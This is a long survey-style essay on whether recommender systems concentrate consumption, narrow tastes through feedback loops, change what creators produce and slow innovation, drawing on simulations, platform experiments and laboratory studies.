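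### Switching off does not have to mean best-sellers

A feed without personal data becomes concentrated if it ranks items by average appeal, but platforms can fill it in other ways, such as picking items at random. *Hate in the Time of Algorithms* (2025) reports an experiment covering 8 million people in which an Indian social media platform with about 200 million users replaced personalised feeds with randomly picked content. The study is about toxic posts, not concentration, but a random draw gives each post in the pool the same chance of appearing, however popular it is, so exposure should become more even.

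Random recommendations show people a lot they don't want. In Zielnicki and colleagues' simulation, random titles lowered engagement by 16% and popular titles by 12%. A platform that wants to keep people watching would therefore prefer the popular list as its option without profiling, even though that list produced much higher concentration, as measured by HHI. Regulators who care about variety as well as privacy would have to consider what the alternative feed contains, not only whether it exists.

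A feed of the newest posts from accounts that a user follows is still partly personalised, because different people follow different accounts. But it would favour accounts that post often and would rarely show anything from an account the user doesn't already know.

### Recommenders that read descriptions

Language models could change this because they can draw on an item's description, and part of the Netflix work suggests how much that might help. Zielnicki and colleagues built a second version of their model that describes each title by its cast, genre and human-written tags, instead of learning its characteristics from viewing. They then tested how well both versions predicted changes in viewing in the randomised experiment. With data from all 2 million users, the version that learned from viewing explained 73% of the variation, compared with 65% for the version based on descriptions.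 But the viewing-based version needed data from about 30% of those users to overtake the other, and its performance collapsed with very little data.

Long-tail titles have little viewing data, so descriptions should help them most. In terms of Aridor and colleagues' model, a good description provides information about whether a title suits someone, regardless of how many people have watched it. A language model that can read a synopsis might then recommend the long-tail titles that two months of ordinary updates at Netflix barely affected.

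There is also reason to expect the opposite. Someone who asks a chatbot for a good film without mentioning their tastes gives it little information about them, much like Alibaba's recommender without personal data. The safest answer is then a film that most people like. The text that language models learn from also contains far more about famous films than obscure ones, so their knowledge may be biased towards popular items too. A detailed request, such as one for a slow Danish crime series without much violence, gives the chatbot much more information and resembles the specific searches that Alibaba's customers made.

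The net effect could therefore depend on how much people tell the system about themselves, but the experiments at Netflix and Alibaba can't test this because neither involved chatbots.

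## Does consumption narrow as a recommender learns from its own effects?

The experiments so far measured what a recommender does within days or weeks. Some people fear that the feedback loop between choices and recommendations makes each person's consumption narrower every year. The writer Eli Pariser popularised the term "filter bubble" for this. Testing the idea takes years of data and a comparison group that the recommender didn't influence. Getting both is hard, so most of the evidence comes from simulations and from records without a comparison group.

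### What a two-week test can miss

Most experiments on online platforms last two weeks or less, according to *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026), which reports on a workshop of 26 experts from 15 platforms and four universities. The experts thought that an effect rarely changes direction after a test ends. In an analysis of 200 tests at Netflix, the launch decision would have been the same after two weeks as after two months in 95% of cases.

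The size of an effect can change over time. On social media, a ranking change can take about a month to show half of its long-run effect on daily users. When YouTube tested a more varied home page for over four months, the gain in daily viewers kept growing.

The known cases where an effect reversed over time mostly involve content quality. When YouTube lowered the ranking of "trashy" videos, watch time was down 0.5% after three weeks but up after three months. Facebook removed some quality signals from the ranking for a random group of users, who were more active after a month but less active after two years.

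These results measure activity, so they are only indirect evidence about variety. Variety could also change more slowly, because the feedback loop works through retraining, and a short test may include little retraining. Even the Netflix test, which had a frozen comparison group, lasted only 60 days.

### One turn of the loop

Suppose an online shop makes 2,000 sales a month without recommendations. A teapot is its 20th best-selling product, with 50 sales, and a lamp is 21st, with 49. The shop then starts recommending its top 20 products, and half of all sales come from the list. The customers who still choose for themselves buy about 25 teapots and 25 lamps. The list sells perhaps another 30 teapots and no lamps. When engineers retrain the system at the end of the month, its data contain about 55 teapot sales and 25 lamp sales, although the two products were one sale apart a month earlier.

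Later rounds add less to the gap because the lamp has already lost its place on the list. They can still widen it if customers' own choices follow popularity, for example through word of mouth.

A personalised recommender adds a second feedback loop through each person's history. When someone accepts a suggested thriller, it joins their history and gives the next version of the system more evidence for suggesting another.

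### Two simulated years

Barlacchi and colleagues ran 24 turns of the feedback loop, with monthly retraining, starting from real records of 1,021 Amazon customers and 366 Last.fm users. The 1,448 Amazon items appear to be product categories such as coffee, and the 9,254 Last.fm items are artists.

The simulation trains and tests the recommender on the first six months of real data, then replaces the real customers with simulated ones. Each buys or plays as many items per day as the real person did. With a fixed probability, the adoption rate, a customer picks from the 20 items that the recommender ranks highest for them. Otherwise they choose from a mixture of currently popular items (40%), their own past favourites (40%) and random items they have never tried (20%). The researchers tested eight algorithms at five adoption rates, from 0 to 1.

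The table compares populations at the end of the two years.

| As adoption rises from 0 to 1 | Amazon | Last.fm |
|---|---|---|
| Evenness of each person's consumption | Small changes, mostly towards more even | Clearly more even with every algorithm |
| Aggregate Gini | Rises with most algorithms, from 0.71 to 0.95 with SpectralCF | Changes little |
| Overlap between users (Jaccard) | More than doubles with three algorithms | Rises by 15% at most |

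SpectralCF looks for large-scale patterns in the network that links users to items. Its concentration probably jumped to 0.95 largely because its recommendations were narrow from the start. Before the simulation began, its top-ten lists for Amazon customers covered only 1.7% of the items, or about 25. The other two algorithms whose concentration rose most steeply, BPR and DCN-V2, covered 7% and 4%, while the remaining five covered between 39% and 71%. On Last.fm, SpectralCF covered 57% of artists and did not cause a similar jump.

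Consumption sometimes became more even without people finding much that was new. With SpectralCF on Last.fm, people spread their plays more evenly over artists they already knew, and artists gained almost no new listeners.

### Does the recommender cause the narrowing?

Barlacchi and colleagues also followed each population from month to month and found that individual diversity fell throughout on both datasets. They conclude that the gains in the table are illusory and that the feedback loop "progressively narrows individuals' consumption set".

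The fall is hard to attribute to the recommender, though, because it is reported at every adoption rate tested, including zero. If people who never follow a recommendation drift in the same way, the cause must be either the model of how people choose for themselves or the measure. The recommender's effect is the difference in the same month between a population that uses it and one that doesn't. In that comparison, recommendations made individual consumption more even, at least on Last.fm.

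The measure itself could make diversity appear to fall, because the individual Gini reflects only how evenly people spread their consumption over items they have already tried. If someone buys coffee and one product they haven't tried before every month, after six months they will have bought coffee six times and six other products once each, for a Gini of 0.36. Two years later they will have bought coffee 30 times and 30 other products once each, for a Gini of 0.47. Their habits haven't changed, and the number of different products they have bought has risen from 7 to 31, but by this measure their diversity has fallen.

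If the monthly figures count everything since the start, as the definition suggests, the set of items a person has consumed can't shrink. An appendix charts the range of items each person consumes, but the conclusion is based on the Gini coefficient.

The more even consumption among people who follow recommendations may also result partly from the setup. Someone who follows the list draws from 20 items in proportion to their scores, which can spread purchases over many of them, while someone choosing alone keeps returning to old favourites.

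### An earlier paper with the same framework

Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues (2025) used the same framework four months earlier in *A Simulation Framework for Studying Systemic Effects of Feedback Loops*, with seven recommenders and 2,191 Amazon customers. That paper and the 2026 one share five authors and a model of customers' choices, so they don't confirm each other independently.

In the 2025 paper, individual customers' purchases became more diverse as adoption rose from 0 to 1, with the individual Gini falling by 11% to 35%, but purchases overall became more concentrated with most algorithms. The gain in individual diversity came from medium and heavy buyers, while the lightest tenth barely changed. With NeuMF, the most accurate algorithm, aggregate concentration ended about the same as with no recommendations, and overlap between customers fell by up to 33%. With LightGCN, overlap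 rose by 110%.

The researchers presented the individual gains as real because they had not yet tracked the individual Gini over time. They also wrote that their results confirm Lee and Hosanagar's retail experiment, but that experiment found no consistent change in individual diversity.

### Training once and training repeatedly

Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt (2018) isolated the effect of retraining in *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility*. Their simulation follows 100 users with fixed tastes for 100 steps. At each step, ten new items appear and every user consumes one item they have not consumed before. The researchers compared training each algorithm once, at the halfway point, with training it at every step after the first ten.

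One study compared each algorithm with an ideal recommender that has access to everyone's true tastes. Even the ideal system makes people somewhat alike, because some people share tastes. When the algorithms were trained only once, overlap between similar users rose slightly above the ideal system's level and then fell back. With repeated training, it stayed above that level for every system except random recommendations, without making users better off. The users who lost most from the system were generally those whose behaviour had become most like that of their nearest neighbour.

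*T-RECS* (2021), which introduces a simulation tool, rebuilt this experiment from the published description and ran it 400 times instead of ten. The results were similar, with much stronger homogenisation when the algorithms retrained repeatedly.

The same research group then found how much this depends on the way users are paired. Chaney and colleagues paired each user with whoever the algorithm currently considered most similar, and measured the overlap within pairs. *Simulation as Experiment* (Winecoff, Sun and colleagues, 2021) paired users by their true tastes instead, changing one line of code out of hundreds. Two of the algorithms, matrix factorisation and content filtering, then made users less alike than the ideal recommender did.

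Both ways of pairing people are reasonable, but they measure different things. An algorithm is likely to give similar lists to two people it considers similar, so the original pairs may be people whose consumption it has made more alike. The second version measures whether people who really share tastes end up with the same items, which the ideal recommender is very good at achieving.

### Longer records of real behaviour

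*Algorithmic Effects on the Diversity of Consumption on Spotify* (Anderson, Maystre and colleagues, 2020) studied more than 100 million listeners. It used 850 million playlists to map songs so that those often appearing together are close, then measured how tightly each listener's songs cluster. Unlike a Gini coefficient, this measure treats two Beatles songs as less varied than a funk song and a Gregorian chant.

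Among paying listeners, the diversity of a person's listening in July 2018 had a correlation of 0.72 with its diversity a month later and 0.56 a year later, so people who listened widely mostly continued to do so. Listening could still have narrowed overall, because the comparison ranks each person against others who play about as much music, and the ranks would stay the same if everyone's listening narrowed equally. People who left the service also drop out of the data, and narrow listeners were more likely to leave.

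Listeners whose range widened over the year shifted towards their own playlists and away from music that Spotify had chosen, which includes radio, charts and editors' playlists as well as personalised lists. Recommendations may have been keeping their listening narrow, or people who became curious for other reasons may have started to build their own playlists. Anderson and colleagues say they can't tell whether the link is causal.

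*Streaming Services and the Homogenization of Music Consumption* (2020) compares people's listening before and after they adopted Spotify. They listened to a wider range of music, which by itself makes overlap with others more likely. After adjusting for this, their listening became less like other people's, and both effects grew over time. The comparison covers the whole service, including its huge catalogue, so it can't isolate the recommender's effect. The same adjustment matters for the Amazon simulation, where overlap between customers rose over time at every adoption rate. With only 1,448 kinds of product, two customers who keep trying new ones will share more of them each year, even without recommendations.

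Nguyen, Hui and co-authors found in 2014 that the range of films recommended by the film-rating site MovieLens narrowed slightly over time, but that consumption narrowed less among users who took the recommendations than among those who didn't. Users chose whether to follow the recommendations, so the two groups may have differed in other ways.

*Deconstructing the Filter Bubble* (Aridor, Gonçalves and Sikdar, 2020) uses a simulation to explain why consumption narrows. In the simulation, people are unsure what they will like, and consuming one item changes what they expect of similar ones. Cautious people therefore stay close to what they know, and their consumption narrows even without a recommender. Recommendations reduce this narrowing but also make different people's consumption more alike.

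*Counting How the Seconds Count* (Masood, Kannan and colleagues, 2025) analysed 2.65 million videos from viewing histories that TikTok users donated. On any one day, people spent much of their time on a few topics, but the topics changed often. Feeds also became more individual over time and did not converge on trending videos. So viewing that looks like a filter bubble on one day may not look like one over a few months. But everyone in the data used TikTok's recommender, so the study can't show how varied their viewing would have been without it.

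### What simulations can establish

A simulation can supply the missing comparison by modelling the same people with and without a recommender. *Multiversal Simulacra* (2021) argues that comparing real platforms cannot isolate the effect of any one feature because they differ in too many ways, but it adds that much work remains on validating simulations.

Winecoff and colleagues distinguish two kinds of model. In the 1950s, the US Army Corps of Engineers built a working model of San Francisco Bay, calibrated it with measurements from the bay, and used it to predict what a proposed dam would do. Thomas Schelling's model of segregation doesn't represent a real city. It shows that one simple preference about neighbours is enough to separate groups, but not how much segregation that preference causes. Most simulations of recommenders are closer to Schelling's. They can show that retraining can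 make people's consumption more alike, and which assumptions that depends on, but not how much it has done so on Amazon or Spotify.

Barlacchi and colleagues come closer to the bay model because they start from real purchases and follow a real calendar. But they assume the adoption rate, and their formula for people's own choices leaves out preferences for particular items, except that past favourites are more likely to be among the options. They could have tested these assumptions because their datasets include what the same people consumed during the two simulated years. They used those records to set how many items each person consumed per day, but compared the simulated consumption patterns with the earlier training data, so we don't know whether any adoption rate reproduces what people went on to buy.

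## Do recommenders change what creators make?

Most of the evidence so far concerns how a recommender spreads attention over a fixed catalogue. But musicians, video makers and newspapers can see which of their work gets recommended and make more of it. Exposure also earns them money. *Algorithmic Attention and Content Creation on Social Media Platforms* (Chen, Li and Preuss, 2026) cites a projection that American social media creators will get 59% of their 2026 income from sponsored posts, 24% from platform payments and 8% from affiliate sales, which are commissions on products they link to. All three tend to grow with the size of the audience, which on many platforms depends largely on the recommender.

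### Three creators and two genres

Suppose a platform has 100 viewers. Seventy like only genre A, 30 like only genre B, and viewers who find nothing suitable leave. Two creators, equally good at both genres, each choose one, and creators in the same genre share its viewers equally. Both choose A, because each gets 35 viewers by sharing A's audience but would get 30 by switching to B. The 30 fans of B leave, even though the recommender would have matched them perfectly with B content if anyone had made it.

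With three creators in A, each would get 23.3 views, so one of them does better by moving to B and getting all 30 views there. Viewers in both groups then have something to watch.

But if the ranker has a popularity bias and shows B's fans popular A videos half the time, a creator who moves to B gets only 15 views, so all three stay in A. B would not get its first creator until the platform had five, because five creators sharing A would get only 14 views each. A B creator would lose 15 views to the bias, but the platform loses all 30 of B's fans because nobody makes anything for them.

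An experiment with a fixed set of videos would miss most of this. It would find that B's fans see some A videos, but not that B videos eventually stop existing.

### When broad appeal is cheap

Real creators also decide how much effort to put in, and they can mix genres. *Supply-Side Equilibria in Recommender Systems* (Jagadeesan, Garg and Steinhardt, 2022) models both choices. A vector u describes how much a user likes, say, drama and comedy, and a vector p describes how much of each a work contains. The work's value to the user is the dot product of the two, which is the product of the drama numbers plus the product of the comedy numbers. The platform knows every user's and every work's vector, and shows each user the work they value most.

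The direction of p is the work's genre, and its length, ‖p‖, is its quality. A producer's profit is

number of users won − ‖p‖^β

The exponent β is at least 1 and sets how steeply costs rise with quality. Doubling the quality of a work doubles its cost when β is 1 and multiplies it by eight when β is 3.

Producers can't each settle on a single work, because either of two tied producers could gain by making theirs slightly better. In equilibrium, they choose works at random from a probability distribution, and none would gain by choosing differently. Jagadeesan and colleagues study equilibria in which all producers use the same distribution, and say that producers specialise if that distribution includes more than one genre.

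Whether creators specialise depends on how much it costs to please everyone with one work. Suppose half the users care only about drama and half only about comedy. A drama that gives its fans a value of 1 costs 1, and so does an equivalent comedy, so serving the two groups separately costs 2. A single work that gives both groups a value of 1 has a length of √2 and costs 2^(β/2). That is 1.41 when β is 1, which makes the mixed work cheaper, but 2.83 when β is 3. The costs are equal when β is 2. Jagadeesan and colleagues prove that up to this value there is an equilibrium in which all creators make the same mix, and that above it every equilibrium of this kind includes several genres.

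The dividing line is higher when people's tastes are more alike. For two equally sized groups whose taste vectors are at an angle θ, it is 2/(1 − cos θ), which is 4 at 60° and about 15 at 30°.

In the model, the number of producers does not affect whether they specialise, because they respond to a crowded market by spending less on quality. The number does matter in the example with three creators, where all videos are equally good and creators can respond to a crowded genre only by leaving it.

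A single genre doesn't serve everyone equally. With 70 fans of A, 30 fans of B and a β of 2 or less, the model's formula gives a common genre worth 0.84 to A's fans and 0.55 to B's fans per unit of quality. That is still better for B's fans than three creators who all make pure A. Creators make no profit on average in a single genre, but they can make one if they specialise, because there is then less competition within each genre.

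The recommender in this model has no popularity bias and makes no mistakes. Creators converge on similar work because broad appeal takes little effort to achieve, so making a real recommender more accurate would not necessarily make their work more varied.

### How exploration can favour the average

Hron, Krauth and colleagues (2022), in *Modeling Content Creator Incentives on Algorithm-Curated Platforms*, leave out production costs and vary the ranker. All works have the same quality, so creators choose only a genre. The ranker does not always show the best match, and its temperature, τ, controls how random it is. The chance that a user sees a work is proportional to e^(score/τ). Suppose the only options are a jazz track, which scores 1 with a jazz fan, and a middle-of-the-road pop song, which scores 0.7. The fan hears the jazz track 95% of the time when τ is 0.1, but only 57% of the time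 when τ is 1.

At the higher temperature τ, a jazz musician gains little from suiting jazz fans exactly, while the pop song still reaches a good share of all listeners. Hron and colleagues prove that when τ is high enough, creators who all make content for the average user have almost nothing to gain by changing. When τ is low, creators look for niches, positioning themselves between their own audience and the nearest rival. Hron and colleagues also simulated 10 or 100 creators competing for users whose tastes came from real film ratings and music listening. With τ at 1, the creators clustered together on both datasets.

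Platforms often add randomness on purpose to learn about items with little data. This exploration should help niche work if the catalogue is fixed, but if creators respond to it, it could discourage people from making niche work at all, for the same reason that B lost its creator when the ranker showed A videos to B's fans.

The effect may be weaker in practice. The pull towards the average fades as τ rises, because views then depend less on what anyone makes. A musician who prefers jazz would then lose little by sticking with it. The model also assumes that creators are equally skilled at everything and know exactly how the system represents their work. It applies the same randomness to every recommendation, whereas a platform can show a new video to a small test audience and then stop.

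Exploration may also affect how many people create. In *Unveiling User Satisfaction and Creator Productivity Trade-Offs in Recommendation Platforms*, Yao, Liao and colleagues (2024) find that ranking purely by relevance pleases users in the short run but leaves a poorer pool of content later. More exploration leads to more new content but may slightly reduce satisfaction. This is compatible with Hron and colleagues' result if exploration spreads views over more creators, so that more people find it worthwhile to post but each has less reason to be different.

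### When tastes and content both drift

Users' tastes are fixed in these models. *User-Creator Feature Polarization in Recommender Systems with Dual Influence* (Lin, Jin and colleagues, 2024) models tastes and content as influencing each other. At each step, the system shows every user one creator. Users' tastes move towards content they like and away from content they dislike. Creators move their content towards the tastes of users who liked it and away from the tastes of those who didn't.

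Lin and colleagues prove that if every creator always has some chance of reaching every user, and neither side changes too fast, everyone ends up either in one group with the same tastes or in two groups with opposite tastes. From almost any starting point, some sequence of recommendations leads to such a state, and the system never leaves it. That sequence always has some chance of occurring, so it eventually will, just as someone who keeps rolling a die will eventually roll ten sixes in a row.

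Showing each user only the closest matches can prevent this. Rewarding variety in each user's list doesn't, and neither does sending a little random traffic to every creator, because that guarantees that every creator can reach every user. The table gives results after 1,000 steps of simulations with 50 creators and 100 users.

| Creators each user can see | Polarisation of creators | Variety of one user's recommendations |
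|---|---|---|
| All 50 | 1.00 | 0.42 |
| Closest 25 | 0.91 | 0.03 |
| Closest 10 | 0.50 | 0.00 |
| Closest 1 | 0.27 | 0.00 |

Polarisation is 1 when all creators are identical or exact opposites, and about 0.27 when they are scattered at random. The remedy keeps creators varied by giving each user almost no variety. The discounting filter in Fleder and Hosanagar's simulation did the reverse.

The proof doesn't give a time limit, and a simulated step doesn't correspond to a set number of days or months. Lin and colleagues also found less polarisation when part of each user's taste could not change. A more basic limitation is that creators in this model never look for a neglected audience. They drift towards whoever sees their work, so, unlike in the three-creator example, crowding does not push anyone into an empty niche.

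### Why poorer matches can mean better content

When a recommender matches viewers to videos by genre alone, the only creator in a genre gets all of its fans, whether the videos are excellent or barely watchable. If it instead sent some viewers to better videos in genres that suited them slightly less, every creator would have a reason to improve. Qian and Jain (2024), in *Digital Content Creation*, find that a platform can gain from imperfect matches for this reason, and that consumers and creators can gain as well.

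The apparent contradiction with the three-creator example, where poor matching left B's fans with nothing, comes from a difference in how videos earn the extra views. In the example, a video earns them by belonging to the popular genre, so creators crowd into that genre, whereas in Qian and Jain's argument it earns them by being good. A real ranker may struggle to separate quality from genre popularity, because view counts reflect both.

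Chen and colleagues work out how a platform funded by advertising would use exposure to motivate creators. Each creator works in one category, and the quality of their work is their ability times their effort. A larger audience leads to more effort, and better content attracts more attention, which the platform can sell to advertisers or direct to other creators. The platform therefore shows people some content that isn't worth their time. The most able creators may even get viewers from other categories, who get no benefit from the content in the model.

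The least able creators get no audience, while those just above a cutoff get a substantial one. Chen and colleagues call this an attention cliff. Suppose an audience of 1,000 would motivate someone to make a video worth two minutes of each viewer's time, but an audience of 100 would motivate only a video worth half a minute. If the video lasts one minute, it is worth watching only if it was made for the larger audience.

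Niche categories have fewer interested viewers to motivate creators, so only very able creators are worth including. The ability cutoff rises further when the platform can't observe creators' ability or how much viewers value quality. Entire categories can disappear, so a system that raises quality can also reduce variety.

Platforms can also pay creators directly. In the model, the platform pays the most able creators, because further exposure is an inefficient way to reward them. When each advertisement earns more, the platform relies more on payments and less on showing people content from categories they don't care about, so recommendations become more relevant.

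Concentrating rewards on fewer creators can raise the quality of the best work. *Entry Barriers in Content Markets* (Zhu, Xie and Cheung, 2025) models creators who compete only on quality for a fixed total reward. Suppose there are three creators, the total reward is 1, and making a work of quality q costs q. By the paper's formulas, average quality is one third whether the best creator takes the whole reward or the top two split it equally. But the best of the three works has an average quality of 0.60 when one creator takes everything, compared with 0.45 when two split the reward. This difference matters if viewers mostly watch the best work.

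With 30 creators and the same total reward, average quality could be at most one thirtieth. Zhu and colleagues show that when rewards depend on rank, established creators' choices can leave a newcomer with no prospect of profit, which protects quality, and that charging an entry fee and adding it to the rewards can raise quality. But their model has no genres, so they can't use it to test whether a fee would also keep out people with unusual ideas.

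### Hiding some of the stars

*The Impact of Recommender Systems on Content Consumption and Production*, by Zeng, Zhang and colleagues, reports an experiment in which a large video platform stopped recommending some of its most-followed creators to a random tenth of its users from 8 to 15 January 2021. The platform classed about 0.3% of creators as highly popular and picked 15% of them at random for removal. It left the recommender otherwise unchanged, and another tenth of users received the usual recommendations.

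The researchers analysed about 50,000 users from each group who had each watched and uploaded at least one video in the previous 30 days. Such users supplied roughly 90% of the platform's videos. The creators recommended to treated users had about 26% fewer followers. Treated users spent 1.34% less time watching and uploaded 2.71% more videos.

They may have uploaded more because they had more time, or because seeing less famous creators made success look more achievable. Zeng and colleagues can't separate these explanations.

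The experiment measured how many videos people made but not how varied they were, so the extra videos could have covered new subjects or copied the same dance. Zeng and colleagues found no significant difference in likes, comments or shares per video over the next two years, which suggests the extra videos were about as good as the rest.

The experiment also tests a different mechanism from the one in the models. Treated users saw different videos, but the platform recommended their own uploads as before, so their reward for posting stayed about the same. If the platform hid the same stars from everyone, other creators would get more views and might post even more, while the stars would lose their audience and might post less.

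### Mass-produced AI videos

Generative AI also changes creators' incentives by making videos cheaper to produce. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Scale over Preference*, studied one channel of a Chinese video platform with over 400 million daily users. The platform introduced its own AI video tool there in early 2024. Between June 2024 and May 2025, about 35% of the channel's active creators used the tool, and AI videos made up about 30% of uploads.

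Shi and colleagues compared 2,497 creators who had started using AI with similar creators who had not. Over two months, the AI users typically posted four more videos, but the two groups got about the same total views. Viewers liked the AI videos less. The share who watched beyond the platform's minimum length was 7.6 percentage points lower than for comparable human-made videos.

The recommender also showed AI videos less. Among 178,854 matched pairs, an AI video typically got 59 fewer showings in its first 31 days, and its exposure dried up about two days sooner. After AI uploads increased, the typical exposure of new AI videos tended to fall. A ranker that predicts watch time could produce this pattern without the platform deliberately penalising AI videos.

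Lower exposure per video may not be enough to discourage mass production. Suppose a filmed video takes ten hours to make and gets 1,000 views, while an AI video takes two hours and gets 600. Ten hours of work then brings 1,000 views from filming or 3,000 from AI. The ranker would have to cut each AI video to 200 views to make the two equally worthwhile, and that may be far fewer than viewers' preferences justify.

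A ranker that relied on the reactions of viewers in general showed fewer AI videos than one that relied on each user's own behaviour. The study compared matched groups rather than running a randomised experiment, and four of its ten authors work at the Chinese video company Kuaishou. It did not measure whether AI videos resembled each other.

Two studies of writing offer some evidence on this question, though both examine a change in the writing tool rather than the ranking. *Introducing AI to an Online Petition Platform Changed Outputs but not Outcomes* (2025) compares countries where a petition site had added an AI writing tool with countries where it had not. The tool raised the average similarity between petitions by about 0.05, on a scale from −1 to 1. But *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Monoculture* (2026) finds that AI made submissions more alike in syntax without a comparable loss of variety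 in meaning.

### What publishers did when the ranking changed

Instagram began to promote video over pictures in May 2022. Bauer and Soulié (2025), in *The impact of recommender system changes on production and consumption of news*, followed 20 French newspapers and magazines through the change, using 23,283 posts. Likes and comments on video posts rose by 45% relative to picture posts, and the outlets increased the share of posts with video by 5% on average. Most of this increase came after Instagram partly reversed the change in July, which Bauer and Soulié take as a sign that publishers needed time to learn.

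All the outlets faced the change at once, so a general move towards video could explain some of the shift. The outlets may also have become more alike in format but not in subject, since Elle and the rugby paper Midi Olympique can film very different things.

In *Platforms as Editors*, Shen (2025) compared the print and online headlines of the same articles in 11 large American newspapers. The online headlines used more partisan language, leaning further left than the print versions at every paper except the Wall Street Journal, where they leaned further right. In July 2022, Facebook announced that it had changed its algorithm to show less political content, and the slant of online headlines immediately moved closer to that of print. The difference in emotional tone between the two did not change.

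Shen compared each paper only with its own print edition, but if the Journal's online headlines moved left and the other papers' moved right, the papers probably became more alike. Facebook's earlier algorithm may therefore have been pushing them apart, creating variety that many readers would be happy to lose. Using a model, Shen estimates that changes to the algorithm could remove about 90% of the extra online slant.

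The best evidence that creators change their subjects concerns payments. *Advertising and Content Differentiation* (Kerkhof, 2024) used features of YouTube's rules that let some creators show more advertisements, and found that those creators made their videos more different from their competitors'. A seminar summary from ZEW, a German economic research institute, reports that their probability of duplicating popular content fell by 20 percentage points, based on about a million videos. Viewers who dislike advertisements can easily switch if many channels cover the same subject, so a creator with more advertisements has a reason to choose a less crowded one. This fits the models in which competition leads creators to make more distinct content, but YouTube's ranking did not change.

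No published study seems to have measured directly whether different creators' work became more alike after a recommender changed. Hron and colleagues explain that such evidence is hard to get because creators take time to adapt, and because a platform can't easily put them into test groups without showing each group's work to only some of its users. The petition study suggests another approach. If a platform changed its ranking in some countries before others, researchers could compare how similar new uploads were in the two sets of countries. They would need separate measures of format and subject, because creators could all switch to 30-second videos and still cover more subjects than before.

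## Does showing what is popular slow innovation?

Diversity describes a set of works at one moment, while innovation concerns how works change over time, so a music chart with forty genres can still sound the same for a decade. Even if researchers could show that creators' work had become more alike, they would not know whether creators had stopped coming up with new things, because a chart on which every song has the same beat can change completely from one year to the next.

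Researchers can measure innovation by how far a new work departs from the one it builds on, how fast a whole field moves away from where it started, and how good the results are. One of these can be high while another is low. A random scribble is very different from the drawing it replaces, but usually worse. A field can move quickly through many small steps in the same direction, or stay near its starting point despite big steps because it keeps returning to the same few ideas.

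It is rarely clear outside a laboratory which work inspired which, so the best evidence on popularity and innovation comes from experiments in which people make small things, such as pixel drawings or lists of unusual uses for a brick.

### Pixel drawings with and without counts

In *Popularity Feedback Constrains Innovation in Cultural Markets*, Gautheron, Marjieh and colleagues (2026) ran 128 separate picture markets online with 1,008 participants. Each picture was a 16-by-16 grid of black or white pixels, and each market started with a single picture. A participant saw up to 12 of the newest pictures in a market, picked one, changed between 1 and 24 of its pixels, and added the result to the market. Each market ran for 60 generations, with one person per generation, which produced 7,680 pictures.

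In half of the markets, participants also saw how many times earlier participants had picked each picture. Each of these markets was paired with one that began with the same picture but showed no counts. The researchers asked everyone to make pictures that later participants would want to pick. Like musicians and scientists, participants faced a dilemma, because a popular picture has proven appeal but anyone who builds on it competes with many similar pictures.

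| | Counts hidden | Counts shown |
|---|---|---|
| Average steps between two pictures in the market's family tree | 4.75 | 4.23 |
| Average share of pixels that differ between two pictures | 19.1% | 16.5% |
| Gini of how often people picked each picture | 0.61 | 0.69 |
| Edits that turned a picture into something fundamentally different | 25% | 22% |
| Edits that extended a feature already there | 20% | 23% |

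The pictures were less diverse when people saw counts, including on a third measure that used an image-recognition model to compare what the pictures represent. The markets also changed more slowly. Pictures made many generations apart resembled each other more, so the starting picture influenced later ones for longer.

Another 486 people rated the pictures from 1 to 9 for appeal, aesthetics and creativity. Until generation 47, pictures from the markets with counts scored lower on aesthetics and creativity, but the differences in appeal were small.

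Gautheron and colleagues also estimated why people picked the pictures they did. Without counts, about 49% of picks reflected the qualities of the picture, 43% looked random and 5% followed popularity. With counts, the shares were 45%, 26% and 26%. So the counts mostly influenced choices that would otherwise have looked random, and only slightly reduced the share based on the pictures' qualities. Only about 3% of picks in either group favoured unpopular pictures, although the researchers note that their model could mistake this strategy for random choice.

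Showing counts had a modest effect on the edits themselves. Disruptive edits, which turned a picture into something fundamentally different, made up 22% of edits with counts and 25% without them, a difference of about one in every 33 edits. The odds ratio was about 0.84, with a 95% interval from 0.73 to 0.96.

It is not clear that counts made people more cautious when they drew. Counts also changed which pictures people started from, and some pictures may be harder to turn into something else. For example, people might be more likely to lengthen a recognisable cat's tail than to redesign the picture completely. Gautheron and colleagues say control experiments would be needed to separate the two explanations.

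### Why the quality gap may have closed

In the last 12 generations, the gap in quality shrank, and the pictures from markets with counts may have been better on some measures. The evidence for this reversal is weak, with a p-value of 0.14 for both appeal and aesthetics. If counts made no difference, a gap at least that large would still appear about one time in seven.

Gautheron and colleagues explain the possible reversal with a simple model, in which a picture is a string of ones and zeros and its quality is the number of ones. In each round, a simulated person picks the best string in the market half the time and a random one otherwise, then flips a few digits at random.

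Suppose a string has 100 binary digits, 30 of them ones, and the goal is to make them all ones. Flipping ten random digits turns about seven zeros into ones and three ones into zeros, for an average gain of four ones, while flipping two gains only 0.8. Big changes are better at this stage because most of the digits are wrong. Once the string has 80 ones, flipping ten digits loses six ones on average, while flipping two loses only 1.2.

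People who saw counts made smaller edits, so the model predicts that their pictures would improve more slowly at first but be damaged less later. The aesthetic ratings fit this prediction, since edits made without counts did more for a picture's rating early on but did worse later. Popularity may also have helped good designs survive. A market showed only its 12 newest pictures, so a design lasted only if people kept copying it, and a high count encouraged them to copy it.

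There are two reasons to doubt this explanation, even if the reversal is real. People who saw counts changed 15.7 pixels on average and people who didn't changed 17.0, a small difference to produce a large change in quality. Also, the model has a perfect string, all ones, but there is no perfect drawing, so a market that protects a style could fall behind again if audiences get bored with it.

### A count is not a recommender

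All participants in a market saw the same 12 newest pictures, whether or not they saw counts. A personalised recommender could give illustrators more varied starting points than any shared list, by sending one to woodcuts and another to manga, but it could also show both of them the same five popular artists.

The experiment is therefore evidence about the effect of showing creators like counts, play counts and similar displays rather than no information about popularity, much as Music Lab was for listeners. The effect could be weaker or stronger outside the laboratory. Gautheron and colleagues' participants were biased towards popular items, but the researchers cite two studies that found no sign of this bias on Twitter, and suggest that it may appear where producers have more at stake. Their participants also never learned how well their own pictures did, whereas many creators check their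 numbers daily and earn money from them.

### Following the same people

Researchers at the University of Rochester led two experiments on what happens when people take inspiration from the same sources. Participants had to think of unusual uses for everyday objects, such as using a pencil as a dart.

The first study, *Creativity in temporal social networks* (Baten, Bagley and colleagues, 2019), had 288 participants. In each of six trials, six people recorded their ideas in advance and served as sources. For each of five objects, another 36 people listed ideas alone for three minutes, saw the ideas of two of the sources, and then had three more minutes to add to their lists. Half of them could change whom they followed after each object, and the other half kept the sources the researchers had assigned. A separate group of 36 people worked entirely alone.

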